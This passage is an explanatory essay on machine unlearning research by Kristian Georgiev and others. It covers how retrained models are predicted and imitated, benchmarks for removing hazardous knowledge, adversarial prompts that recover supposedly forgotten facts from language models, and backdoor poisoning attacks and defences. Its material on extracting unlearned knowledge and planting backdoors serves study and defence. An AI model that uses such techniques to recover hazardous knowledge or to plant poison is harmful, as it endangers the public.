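# Kristian Georgiev's research and the removal of hazardous knowledge from AI models

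## Who Georgiev is and what unlearning is meant to do

Machine unlearning is a set of techniques for changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been in its training data, with less computation than retraining it. A developer may want this because a person has asked for their data to be deleted, a publisher objects to the use of its articles, or someone planted harmful examples in the training set. A developer may also want to remove knowledge that would help a user build a biological weapon. *Machine unlearning with Olmo* (2025), from the research institute Ai2, argues more generally that society needs some way to correct AI systems after release because they are now used in health, education, finance and public services.

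Deleting a record from a database means removing a row. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, gives the example of Google, which took links out of its search index when people invoked the "right to be forgotten" in Article 17 of the EU's privacy regulation, the GDPR. A neural network has no row to remove for each training example, because training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights a little at a time and mixes the traces of each example with those of all the others.

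Discarding the model and training a new one from scratch without the unwanted data is certain to work, but it costs about as much as the original training run and has to be repeated for each new request. Liu adds that finding the unwanted data is also expensive, and imagines searching a trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) for every Harry Potter reference. Liu suggests that companies that already retrain on a schedule could save up deletion requests for the next run. That might work for a privacy request with a generous deadline, but it is less suitable for a dangerous flaw in a model already in use.

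### Georgiev's work

Kristian Georgiev came to unlearning from data attribution, the study of how a model's outputs depend on its training examples. Attribution methods that used little computation worked poorly on deep neural networks, and the accurate ones required researchers to train thousands of models. Georgiev's MIT thesis, *Data Attribution* (2023), which the computer scientist Aleksander Mądry supervised, presents TRAK, a method that matches the accurate ones with only a handful of trained models. Georgiev, Sung Min Park and three others had published the method earlier that year as *TRAK* (2023), with tests on image classifiers, the language models BERT and mT5, and CLIP, a model that links images to text. The thesis extends it to diffusion models, which generate images.

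The bibliography ML Anthology lists twelve entries for Kristian Georgiev from 2021 to 2025, four of them workshop papers. The early ones are theoretical, on subjects such as privacy in statistical estimation. From 2023 on, nearly all concern the link between training data and model behaviour. "Rethinking Backdoor Attacks", a 2023 paper with Alaa Khaddaj as first author, is about poisoned training data. At ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference, Georgiev was one of four presenters of the tutorial *Data Attribution at Scale*. It surveyed the field with a focus on "predictive" attribution, which means forecasting what a model would do if its training data were different.

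*Attribute-to-Delete* applies that kind of forecast to unlearning. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues released the paper in October 2024, and it appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025 as *Machine Unlearning via Simulated Oracle Matching*. Its four joint first authors are Georgiev, Roy Rinberg of Harvard, Sung Min Park and Shivam Garg. Their method, Datamodel Matching (DMM), predicts the outputs a retrained model would produce, then fine-tunes the existing model to reproduce them.

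Georgiev is next listed as an author on Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues' *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two language models whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to download. The card lists its authors under OpenAI, and the bibliographic page *Kristian Georgiev* includes it in the same record as the MIT papers. The card dates from August 2025 and is the latest first-hand sign of where he works; his homepage still describes him as a second-year doctoral student. He is one of more than 120 authors, and the author list does not show which part of the work was his.

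Georgiev's homepage lists his interests as the science of deep learning, adversarial robustness and privacy. He has published methods but no position on AI risk, so any argument that his research is valuable for safety has to rest on what the methods do.

### What counts as having unlearned

Georgiev and colleagues use a standard formal setting, in which a training algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ takes a dataset $S$ and returns a model $\mathcal{A}(S)$. The *forget set* $S_F$ is the part of $S$ whose effect the developer wants to remove, and the *retain set* $S_R = S \setminus S_F$ is the rest. The *retrained model* $\mathcal{A}(S_R)$ is trained from scratch on the retain set only. Papers in this area often call it the "oracle".

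Training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights and in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data give two slightly different networks. $\mathcal{A}(S_R)$ is therefore a probability distribution over models. An unlearning algorithm $\mathcal{U}$, which receives the trained model and the forget set, is *exact* if for every possible forget set

$$\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(S), S_F) \stackrel{d}{=} \mathcal{A}(S_R),$$

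where the $d$ over the equals sign means "has the same distribution as". The unlearned model need not equal any particular retrained model. It has to be one that retraining could have produced, with the same probability.

There are ways to achieve this short of full retraining. Liu describes a scheme called SISA, which splits the training set into $N$ separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions. To forget an example, the developer retrains only the model whose part contained it, at roughly $1/N$ of the full cost. The price is that no single model ever learns from all the data, which goes against the way developers build large models. For deep networks, then, most researchers settle for an approximate version. An algorithm achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-*unlearning* if, for every forget set and every set of models $\mathcal{O}$,

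$$\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(S), S_F) \in \mathcal{O}] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{A}(S_R) \in \mathcal{O}] + \delta,$$

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(S_R) \in \mathcal{O}] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(S), S_F) \in \mathcal{O}] + \delta.$$

$\mathcal{O}$ can stand for any property a model might have, such as labelling a certain photograph "dog". The two inequalities require unlearned models to have the property about as often as retrained ones, up to a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ and a small allowance $\delta$. For example, suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.01$, and 20% of retrained models label the photograph "dog". Since $e^{0.1}$ is about 1.105, between roughly 17% and 23% of unlearned models must do the same. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the definition reduces to exact unlearning.

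The form comes from differential privacy, a theory of how to limit what a published result reveals about any one person's data. Here it similarly ensures that someone who inspects the unlearned model can infer hardly more about the forget set than they could from a model that never used it. There are fast algorithms that provably do this for simple models, such as linear regression. For large neural networks, the provable methods tend to reduce the model's accuracy or require a different training process from the start, and the other methods are heuristics that need testing.

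Testing whether a model meets this definition is hard because the definition compares distributions over models with millions or billions of parameters. An outsider also can't tell by inspecting the weights. In Liu's simple example, all the data points lie exactly on one line, so a regression gives the same line after any single point is removed. An audit of the finished model therefore can't show whether that point was used to fit it.

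### Removing data and removing a capability

All of the above concerns removing the influence of particular data, which was the field's original aim and came from privacy law. Unlearning now often means removing a capability from a model instead. Liu draws a similar distinction between "access revocation", which returns data to an owner who wants it back and may require proof, and "model correction", which repairs a model that learned something undesirable and may need only a good empirical result.

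A method can achieve one of these aims without the other. Suppose a model learned about a pathogen from a thousand documents, and the developer perfectly removes the influence of fifty of them. The result matches a model retrained without those fifty, but it may answer questions about the pathogen as well as before, because the other 950 documents contain the same facts. This is complete success by the definitions above, but a failure for someone worried about weapons. A model can also fail every question on a subject and yet resemble nothing that retraining would have produced.

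A capability also has no natural forget set. Liu's example is the association "Biden is the US president", which in 2024 appeared in news articles, books and casual messages in many variations. Nobody could list every occurrence, and it is unclear how much related information should be deleted, such as the colour of Biden's cat. Without a complete list, there is no definite retain set, and so no definite retrained model to compare with.

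Poisoned data is easier to unlearn than hazardous knowledge, which usually has more sources. If an attacker's examples are the only source of a bad behaviour, and the developer knows which examples they are, a model retrained without them lacks the behaviour, and a good imitation of that model should lack it too.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, made the removal of such knowledge a measurable goal. They noted that most earlier unlearning methods erased specific samples or facts rather than whole domains. Their benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), consists of about 4,000 multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so the academics and consultants who wrote the set asked about knowledge that precedes the dangerous kind, is closely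 related to it or forms a component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge an attacker would need, but a high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, because it may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

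Li and colleagues turned to unlearning because they saw gaps in the alternatives. Training a model to refuse harmful requests leaves the knowledge in place for anyone who gets around the refusal. Filtering hazardous text out of the training data helps, but a user who can fine-tune the model can put it back. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can apply unlearning after a user fine-tunes it and before it answers anyone. Alongside the WMDP questions, they released an unlearning method that lowered WMDP scores while mostly preserving general ability. They acknowledged that unlearning could also hurt defenders, since much of the knowledge, especially in cybersecurity, is as useful to them as to attackers. They proposed that companies offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved professionals.

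The WMDP benchmark is still in use, but the meaning of unlearning terms has shifted considerably. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, the "forget set" for the WMDP experiments is a collection of papers and documents on a hazardous domain, and the "retain set" is Wikitext, a body of Wikipedia articles. Neither is a record of what the two language models in the experiments, Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B, were trained on. Success means lower accuracy on WMDP with little loss on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. These scores can show that a model answers worse, but not that it resembles a model that was never trained on the documents.

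Georgiev and colleagues explicitly choose the other aim. They consider unlearning successful when the model's outputs are statistically indistinguishable from those of a retrained model. Their introduction mentions wider applications, including poisoned data, copyright and the alignment of language models, for which they cite the WMDP paper. But their experiments use image classifiers with few classes and do not involve hazardous knowledge.

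### The safety case for data attribution

DMM depends on data attribution, and others have argued that attribution could reduce extreme risks from AI. In *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, a report that grew out of a commission from the Future of Life Foundation, Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024) saw promise in technical safety, where researchers could check whether a model draws on training examples that display deception or power-seeking. They judged this potential comparable to that of mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal workings. They expected only marginal benefits to society at large, and thought better attribution would probably speed up AI capabilities, for example by making models smaller and more efficient, which they counted as a clear negative. Still, they thought the safety potential would probably outweigh the drawbacks in the long run. When they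 made this forecast, nobody had yet tried the efficient attribution methods on the largest models. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) expresses a similar hope more cautiously, since most attribution methods scale poorly and often miss relevant training examples.

Some small-scale evidence has appeared since. In *DATE-LM* (2025), researchers removed the 30 training examples that an attribution method ranked as most unsafe, then retrained the model. In one test setting, this improved safety more than removing 30 examples chosen by other detection methods. In *Concept Influence* (2026), fine-tuning on an ordinary dataset raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its score for "evil" behaviour from about 0.5 to 2.3. Selecting the data by attribution scores partly eased this trade-off. In both cases, the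 researchers filtered the data and then trained the model. Georgiev and colleagues use attribution to predict the result of such training, so that a developer need not retrain for every deletion.

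## How the method predicts a retrained model and imitates it

Most unlearning methods for neural networks fine-tune the trained model. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which takes small steps to lower the loss, a measure of how far the model's output is from the right answer. Unlearning usually starts with gradient ascent on the forget set, which takes steps in the opposite direction to raise the loss there. It then uses ordinary descent on the retain set to preserve the model's other abilities. Descent on the retain set alone achieves little, because the model already fits those examples and hardly changes when trained on them again.

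### The missing targets problem

Ascent should stop when the loss on each forgotten example reaches the value it would have in a retrained model, but the developer has no retrained model and so doesn't know that value. Georgiev and colleagues, following earlier tests by Jamie Hayes and co-authors, call this the *missing targets* problem. The right value differs between examples. It may be high for an unusual photograph that the original model had memorised, and barely above the starting value for one that resembles many pictures in the retain set.

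In an online explainer, Georgiev, Park and colleagues imagine a language model that has to unlearn the Harry Potter books. The line "He made several important telephone calls and shouted a bit more" could come from many other books, so a model never trained on the series might still be able to complete it. Raising the loss on such lines damages the model's general English. The loss on retain examples that resemble forgotten ones should also go up after unlearning, contrary to what the recipe assumes.

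SCRUB, the leading method at the time, pushes the model's predictions away from the original ones on the forget set while keeping them close on the retain set. As SCRUB ran, Georgiev and colleagues measured how well the model's output on individual images matched the outputs of retrained models. Images reached their best match at different times, and many then overshot it. Stopping early therefore leaves some images only partly unlearned, while running longer overshoots on others.

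Language models have the same problem. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) retrained Llama2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, without a forget set of questions and answers. The retrained model gave the forget-set answers widely varying probabilities, so no single target probability would have suited them all. On one question about a novelist, a broken model that only repeated the word "keen" scored better on the gradient-ascent objective than the retrained model, which gave a fluent answer with a different book title.

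### Matching a retrained model's outputs

Suppose the developer could see a retrained model's outputs, though not its weights. Every example would then have a target. *Oracle matching* takes the forget set and a small random sample of the retain set, and fine-tunes the existing model to minimise

$$\sum_{x} \lVert f_x(\theta) - f^{\text{oracle}}(x) \rVert^2 .$$

Here $f_x(\theta)$ is the output of the model with weights $\theta$ on input $x$, and $f^{\text{oracle}}(x)$ is the retrained model's output. An image classifier's output is a list of scores, one for each class. Training changes an example's output less as it nears the target, so extra training does little harm. In the experiments, outputs rarely overshot their targets, and the method worked with a much wider range of step sizes than SCRUB did.

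A model fine-tuned to agree with the retrained one on a sample mostly agreed with it elsewhere too, provided that the sample contained enough forget examples and that its retain examples made up at least about 4% of the training data. Oracle matching used less than 5% of the compute of full retraining, while training a new model from scratch needed more than 60% to do as well on the forget set.

Georgiev and colleagues also proved that oracle matching converges faster than stochastic gradient descent in ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. This problem has a single best solution, so gradient descent on the retain set will eventually find the retrained model even without oracle targets. With randomly chosen batches of data, the expected squared error of oracle matching shrinks geometrically, by at least a constant factor per step, while the error of stochastic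 gradient descent cannot shrink faster than the order of $1/t^2$ after $t$ steps. Oracle matching is faster because the retrained model fits every oracle target exactly and is therefore optimal for every batch, whereas batches of real labels have different optimal solutions. The proof assumes true oracle outputs and does not cover errors in predicting them.

### Predicting the outputs without retraining

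Oracle matching needs outputs from the very model that the developer wants to avoid training. DMM replaces them with predictions, in three steps.

The first step is to fit a *datamodel* for each input $x$ that the fine-tuning will use. This is a linear function that predicts the output on $x$ of a model trained on any subset $S'$ of the data:

$$\hat f_x(S') = \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S'} \beta_i(x).$$

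The weight $\beta_i(x)$ estimates how much training on example $i$ adds to the model's output on $x$. To find the weights, the developer trains many models on random halves of the training set and records each one's output on $x$. A sparse regression then relates these outputs to the examples each model was trained on. It sets most weights to zero because most training images don't affect the output on a given photograph. The same models can be used for every input, but each input and each class needs its own regression.

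The second step predicts what a retrained model would output. Removing the forget set $S_F$ removes its terms from the sum, so the prediction is the current model's output minus those weights:

$$h(x) = f_x(\theta) - \sum_{i \in S_F} \beta_i(x).$$

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a dog a score of 4.0 for "dog". The forget set contains this photograph, with a weight of 0.8, and two similar ones, with weights of 0.5 and 0.3. The target score is $4.0 - (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 2.4$. Subtracting only the photograph's own weight would give $4.0 - 0.8 = 3.2$, which would leave half of the forget set's influence on the score.

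Georgiev and colleagues tried this shortcut on real data. It worked as well as the full sum for random forget sets, whose images are seldom closely related. It was clearly worse for sets of similar images, and multiplying all the self-effects by a constant did not fix this. Real deletion requests usually concern related material, so the effects between examples matter.

In the third step, the developer runs oracle matching with $h(x)$ in place of the retrained model's outputs. The developer could instead leave the weights unchanged and answer users with $h(x)$, but every new input would then need its own datamodel. The original model would also remain in storage, which may violate a privacy request, and the developer would have no unlearned model to share.

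TRAK, the faster attribution method that Georgiev helped develop, avoids most of the training in the first step. For each example, it computes a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the output would change if each of the network's weights changed slightly. A random projection shortens these lists, to about 16,000 entries in the DMM experiments, while roughly preserving how similar they are. TRAK then treats the network as a linear model that takes the short lists as inputs. For such a model, a formula gives the approximate effect of removing an example without retraining. Averaging over several saved copies of the network makes the estimate more accurate.

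### Results on image classifiers

The main experiments used ResNet-9, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. Of the nine forget sets, three were random and six were groups of 10 to 500 related images, such as dogs facing the same way. A second series used the larger ResNet-18 on Living-17, a subset of the ImageNet photo collection. It had one random forget set of 500 images and two sets of 200 images from a single subtype within a class. The researchers found the related CIFAR-10 groups by analysing the datamodel weights, which may favour a method built on those weights. The Living-17 groups came from existing ImageNet labels, so they avoid this concern.

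The researchers evaluated the methods using KLoM, which measures how far an unlearned model's outputs are from those of retrained models. By this measure, DMM came close to full retraining and did about as well as oracle matching with real outputs. The older methods often did worse overall than leaving the model untouched. They did so despite having some advantage in the comparison, because the researchers tuned them separately for each forget set but kept most of DMM's settings fixed.

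The older methods could also harm the classifier. On one group of 100 related images, SCRUB reduced accuracy to 82.0%, compared with 88.5% for retrained models. Gradient ascent on another group reduced it to 10.9%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. DMM stayed between 89.4% and 90% on all nine CIFAR-10 sets, roughly a percentage point above the retrained models, which suggests that the imitation is not exact. KLoM also showed a mismatch on a minority of images outside the forget set, most strongly on retain images. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning reverses some of the overfitting from the original training.

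Using TRAK to make the predictions cut the attribution step's compute by a factor of 1,000. The unlearned models then matched retrained models less closely, but still much more closely than those from any earlier method with the same fine-tuning budget.

### The cost of the predictions

The compute figures for DMM cover fine-tuning but not the datamodels, for which the researchers trained 20,000 CIFAR-10 networks on half the data each. If half the data takes half the compute, that equals roughly 10,000 full trainings, though the paper does not include this conversion. Unlearning was also effective with only 1,000 networks, or roughly 500 full trainings. As the researchers increased the number from 1,000 to 40,000, the datamodels kept getting better at predicting the effect of random deletions, but the quality of unlearning levelled off.

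Georgiev and colleagues defend the omission by arguing that the datamodels are computed once and used for many deletion requests, and that other unlearning papers also leave out such preparation. By the same rough count, if fine-tuning takes 5% of the compute of a training run, the less compute-intensive version of DMM saves compute only after more than 500 requests that would each have required retraining. The full version needs more than 10,000. A thousandfold reduction from TRAK would lower the full version's threshold to about a dozen requests, with some loss of quality.

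Yet the experiments removed only one forget set from each model. Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that after many deletions, the model might drift so far from the original that the datamodels need recalibrating. A developer could instead restart from the original model each time with a larger forget set, but the datamodels would then have to predict the removal of more and more data. So the savings depend on repeated deletions, which nobody has tested.

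The method also needs more computation as the number of possible outputs grows. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every position. Georgiev and colleagues write that predicting every class score this way would take a great deal of computation, and that language models will need additional techniques.

### Attribution since 2025 and language models

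DMM can use predictions from any attribution method, so progress in attribution should carry over to unlearning. The largest advance came in *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025); Andrew Ilyas is also an author of the DMM paper. MAGIC assigns each example a weight that sets how much it counts in training, then works backwards through every training step to calculate exactly how the final output responds to a small change in each weight. Adding up the responses for a forget set gives a linear prediction of the same kind as $h(x)$.

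Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% portions of the training data, retrained, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The test was harder than usual for the older methods because the predictions had to match one particular model, with all the random choices of training held fixed. MAGIC's accuracy fell as the deleted share grew towards 20%.

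Each predicted output, however, takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. To unlearn 100 CIFAR-10 images with DMM, a developer needs targets for those images and about 2,000 retain images, each with ten class scores, or about 21,000 outputs in total. If MAGIC handles them one at a time, it will use at least as much compute as 63,000 training runs. By this estimate, which appears in neither paper, MAGIC would use several times more compute than the 20,000 networks trained on half the data that it replaced. Ilyas and Engstrom mention near-perfect unlearning only as a future use.

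A version of the method that needs less compute loses most of the accuracy. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) ran the backward calculation on mixtures of outputs and estimated the individual effects from the results. For 500 CIFAR-10 test images, using 50 runs instead of 500 gave predictions with a correlation of 0.34 with real retraining, compared with 0.91 for full MAGIC. On a language model with 92 million parameters, the correlations were 0.39 and nearly 1. Doubling the number of runs raised the lower correlations to only 0.45 for the images and 0.55 for the language model.

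Both language-model results concern fine-tuning, which is much shorter than the initial training in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on small language models that they trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over a full run of about 30,500 steps, the numbers in the calculation grew until nearly 45% of the scores overflowed. Capping the numbers prevented the overflow, but the predictions were then close to chance, with correlations of about 0.2. Over windows of 100 steps, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99 for the larger model. However, such a window covers only the examples used in those steps, and documents on a dangerous subject may be anywhere in the training data.

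Datamodels, TRAK and MAGIC all assume that the effect of removing a group of training examples is the sum of its members' effects. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, warns that this linear assumption may fail for groups of many closely related examples. Suppose that any one of ten near-identical photographs is enough to teach a model something. In a random half of the data, a given photograph makes a difference only if the other nine are all absent, which happens one time in 512. The regression therefore gives each photograph about 1/512 of the total effect, and the ten weights together predict only 2% of the effect of deleting all ten. The related groups in the DMM experiments were evidently far less redundant, since the predictions for them were good. Facts that appear in hundreds of documents may be closer to the photograph example.

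Gunn's alternative also stores information about how examples act in combination, and more computation can make its error as small as the user wants. The user does not have to specify in advance which outputs to predict, which would suit DMM. This error guarantee depends on a condition called stability, which limits how sharply the outputs respond to changes in the data. Gunn has checked this condition only in a few experiments on microgpt, a minimal language model.

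None of this later work applies DMM to a language model. Lu and colleagues come closest to attribution-guided unlearning, but they judged many attribution methods, including datamodels, too computationally demanding. They instead trained a classifier to guess which data owner's material a response drew on, then used reinforcement learning to steer the model away from responses the classifier linked to the forget set. The classifier does not predict what a retrained model would write, and they acknowledge that they cannot directly show that low scores mean perfect unlearning. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) did apply oracle matching to language models, but it used outputs from models actually trained without the forget set, and the matched models quickly relearned what they had lost.

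## Testing the match with retraining, and the case of poisoned data

Nobody can check the formal definition of unlearning directly on a large network. Comparing the weights of one unlearned network with those of one retrained network is not very informative either, because two networks can compute the same function with very different weights, as Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*. Researchers therefore compare the networks' outputs instead.

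### Guessing which examples the model has seen

The strongest test before DMM was U-LiRA, which Hayes and colleagues built as a guessing game. The tester holds some examples out of training, trains many models on random parts of the remaining data, and applies the unlearning method to each. An adversary then sees a model's output on one example and guesses whether the model has unlearned that example or was never trained on it. For a classifier, the output is usually the *margin*, a measure of how strongly the model favours the right class over the others. After perfect unlearning, the adversary can be right only half the time. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, any adversary would be right at most about 53% of the time.

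Earlier versions of the game used one decision rule for every example. Hayes and colleagues gave the adversary a separate rule for each example, because a margin that is normal for an unusual photograph may be revealing for an ordinary one. Against this stronger adversary, existing unlearning methods offered much less protection than researchers had reported, both for CIFAR-10 classifiers and for the language model PaLM 2. Two leading methods also increased what the model leaked about more than half of the training examples that nobody had asked to delete.

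However, a model reduced to random guessing passes U-LiRA even though it is useless, because it treats forgotten and unseen examples exactly alike.

### KLoM

Georgiev and colleagues closed this gap by comparing unlearned models with retrained ones directly. Their measure is the *KL divergence of margins*, or KLoM. For an input $x$,

$$\text{KLoM}(x) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_x(\mathcal{A}(S_R)) \,\big\|\, f_x(\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(S), S_F))\big),$$

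where $f_x$ now stands for the margin on $x$. Each side is a distribution of margins over many models. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical, and grows as values that are common under $P$ become rare under $Q$.

The researchers produce 100 unlearned models and 100 retrained ones. For each example, they collect the two sets of 100 margins and estimate the divergence between them. They do this for examples from the forget set, the retain set and a validation set that no model trained on. For each group, they report the average and the 95th percentile, the value that only one example in twenty exceeds. The percentile is useful because a method can have a good average and still fail badly on a few examples, which may be the ones that someone wanted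 removed.

For two bell curves with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence is $(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 / 2\sigma^2$. Suppose retrained models give a photograph an average margin of 2.4, unlearned models give it 3.4, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. KLoM is then $1^2 / (2 \times 0.25) = 2$. This is a poor match, because someone who saw a single margin and guessed "unlearned" if it was above 2.9 and "retrained" if it was below would be right 84% of the time. If the unlearned average were 2.5, KLoM would be 0.02.

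A model that guesses at random scores badly because its margins are far from those of a working classifier. The definition also allows other reference models, such as ones trained with a different algorithm, as long as they are useful and were trained without the forget set.

### What a good score leaves open

Researchers still have to train the reference models, and each new forget set needs a new batch. Hayes and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. At that price, a hundred retrained copies would cost $10 billion. Researchers can validate a method on small networks, but the developer of a frontier model has to trust that the result holds for a much larger one. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions that depend on a retrained model "generally not auditable" and proposes a test of statistical independence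 that does not need one.

KLoM also evaluates an algorithm over many runs, whereas a user or regulator receives one model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that inspecting a neural network, like inspecting Liu's regression line, can't establish whether the developer unlearned an example. Each training step follows the average gradient of a small batch of examples, and different batches can give almost the same average. A dishonest developer could replace every batch in the training log that contained the deleted example with another that leads to nearly the same step. The log would then describe a way to reach the existing model without the example, even though the model hadn't changed. Thudi and colleagues conclude that only the procedure can count as unlearning, and that outsiders have to audit how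 the developer carried it out. This is a serious problem for privacy law but matters less for safety, where the main concern is what the delivered model can do.

For safety, the more worrying limit is that the comparison covers only the inputs the tester chose. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, gives an example of how much this can matter, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. TOFU's "Forget Quality" score measures how closely an unlearned model resembles one that never learned the facts, where 1 is best. Several methods that fine-tune the model scored above 0.91. The researchers then tested the methods that had done well with eight families of adversarial questions. These questions drew out the supposedly forgotten facts in 72.8% to 84.3% of attempts,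 compared with 87.5% for the model without unlearning. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) describes this as a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

The wording of the question made a large difference. The Taiwanese news report on the study, *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成* (何, 2026), gives an average success rate of 86.6% for the most effective attacks. Multiple-choice questions, the format that WMDP uses, succeeded only 45% to 70% of the time. Questions in seven languages other than English drew out the facts in 33 of 1,116 attempts, so a tester who used only those languages would have thought the unlearning nearly perfect.

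These figures probably overstate how much knowledge remained. A language model scored the answers for leakage, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak, which is a low bar if the scale runs to 1. Adversarial questions may also supply part of the answer. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that tests of this kind often put new information into the model, making it hard to tell what it already knew. Running the same attacks on a model that never saw the facts would show how many of the leaks are guesses. Even so, the small difference from the model without unlearning suggests that the fine-tuning mostly changed how the model answers ordinary questions. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), no standard evaluation yet reliably separates suppressed behaviour from real forgetting.

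### Finding poisoned examples

Unlearning is better suited to poisoned data than to general knowledge. In a typical *backdoor* attack, someone adds a small pattern, such as a red square, to a few training photographs and labels them all "dog". The trained model works normally on photographs without the red square, but labels any photograph with it "dog". The developer has to find the poisoned photographs before unlearning them.

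*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023), on which Georgiev was one of four joint first authors, argues that no defence can find backdoor attacks without making an assumption. Most defences look for outliers, but an attacker's trigger need not look unusual. The researchers pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat photographs and left the labels alone. The pictures were still plausible and correctly labelled, but adding a hat to a photograph of something else then pushed a model trained on them towards "cat". An attacker may not need to change the training data at all. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball" because of how that class looks in the dataset. A defence cannot tell from the data alone that the hat is an attack and the tennis ball is a natural feature.

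Existing defences therefore rely on assumptions, often unstated ones, for instance that the trigger is small or that poisoned images form a separate cluster inside the network. Attackers can design around these. Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the dataset. If $g(k)$ is the average margin on examples with a feature when the training set contains $k$ other examples with it, the feature's strength is

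$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k),$$

the gain from one more such example. An attacker can't easily avoid this assumption, because a trigger has to be strong to work. And if some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to flag the planted one first.

Datamodels let researchers search for the strongest feature without knowing what it looks like. Their weights estimate how much each training example raises the margin on every other. The model learns the same false rule from every poisoned example, so these examples raise one another's margins. The algorithm therefore looks for the group of examples with the largest mutual effect, after correcting for the effect of the data as a whole. An exact search would take too long, so it starts from a random group and swaps examples in and out as long as the total improves. It repeats this 1,000 times for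 each of several group sizes, and gives high scores to the examples that appear often in the resulting groups.

The researchers tried eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and trained 100,000 networks for each to fit the datamodels. In one attack, which poisoned 1.5% of the images, adding the trigger cut accuracy from 86.6% to 19.9%. They removed the 10% of the data with the highest scores and retrained, which brought accuracy on images with the trigger back to 85.1%. Across all eight attacks, retraining brought that accuracy to at least 83%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. A rival defence did slightly better on six of the attacks but reached only 71% on the hardest one.

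The assumption failed at first for one attack that poisoned 5% of the images. A random half of that dataset contains about 1,250 poisoned images, and the model learned the trigger so thoroughly from them that one more made no difference. The measured strength was therefore close to zero. Fitting the datamodels on random 30% portions solved the problem, but the researchers knew this was necessary because they had planted the poison themselves.

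### Removing the poison without retraining

Khaddaj and colleagues deleted the suspicious examples and retrained the model. DMM could in principle replace the retraining, and the same datamodel weights could be used to find and remove the poison, but nobody appears to have published a test of DMM on poisoned data. The nearest work is *Delta-Influence* (2024), which targets poisons with influence functions, the family of attribution methods that includes TRAK.

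The 5% attack suggests one way DMM could fail. If each poisoned image has a weight near zero, the predicted output after removing all of them is almost the same as the current output. DMM would then fine-tune the model towards the behaviour it already has and leave the backdoor in place. Gunn describes this weakness with redundant examples, and an attacker could cause it just by adding more poisoned images.

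Earlier unlearning methods have a poor record on poisoned data. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested several practical methods on image classifiers and language models, using an indiscriminate attack, a targeted attack and a new attack built on Gaussian noise. The methods failed to remove the poison's effects across these attacks and models, even with a relatively large compute budget. Some of them had done well in other evaluations, so Pawelczyk and colleagues warn of a "false sense of confidence". They see some promise in unlearning but only limited benefit over retraining so far. Seth Neel co-wrote both this paper and the DMM paper, which came out four months later, so the findings here apply to the older methods.

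Other results are more mixed. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) reports that unlearning reduced the damage from deliberately wrong labels, but no method removed it completely. *MUBox* (2025) gave each method the full list of poisoned images and found that success varied greatly with the type of attack, so a method that removes one simple backdoor may do little against another kind of poison.

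### When the developer finds only part of the poison

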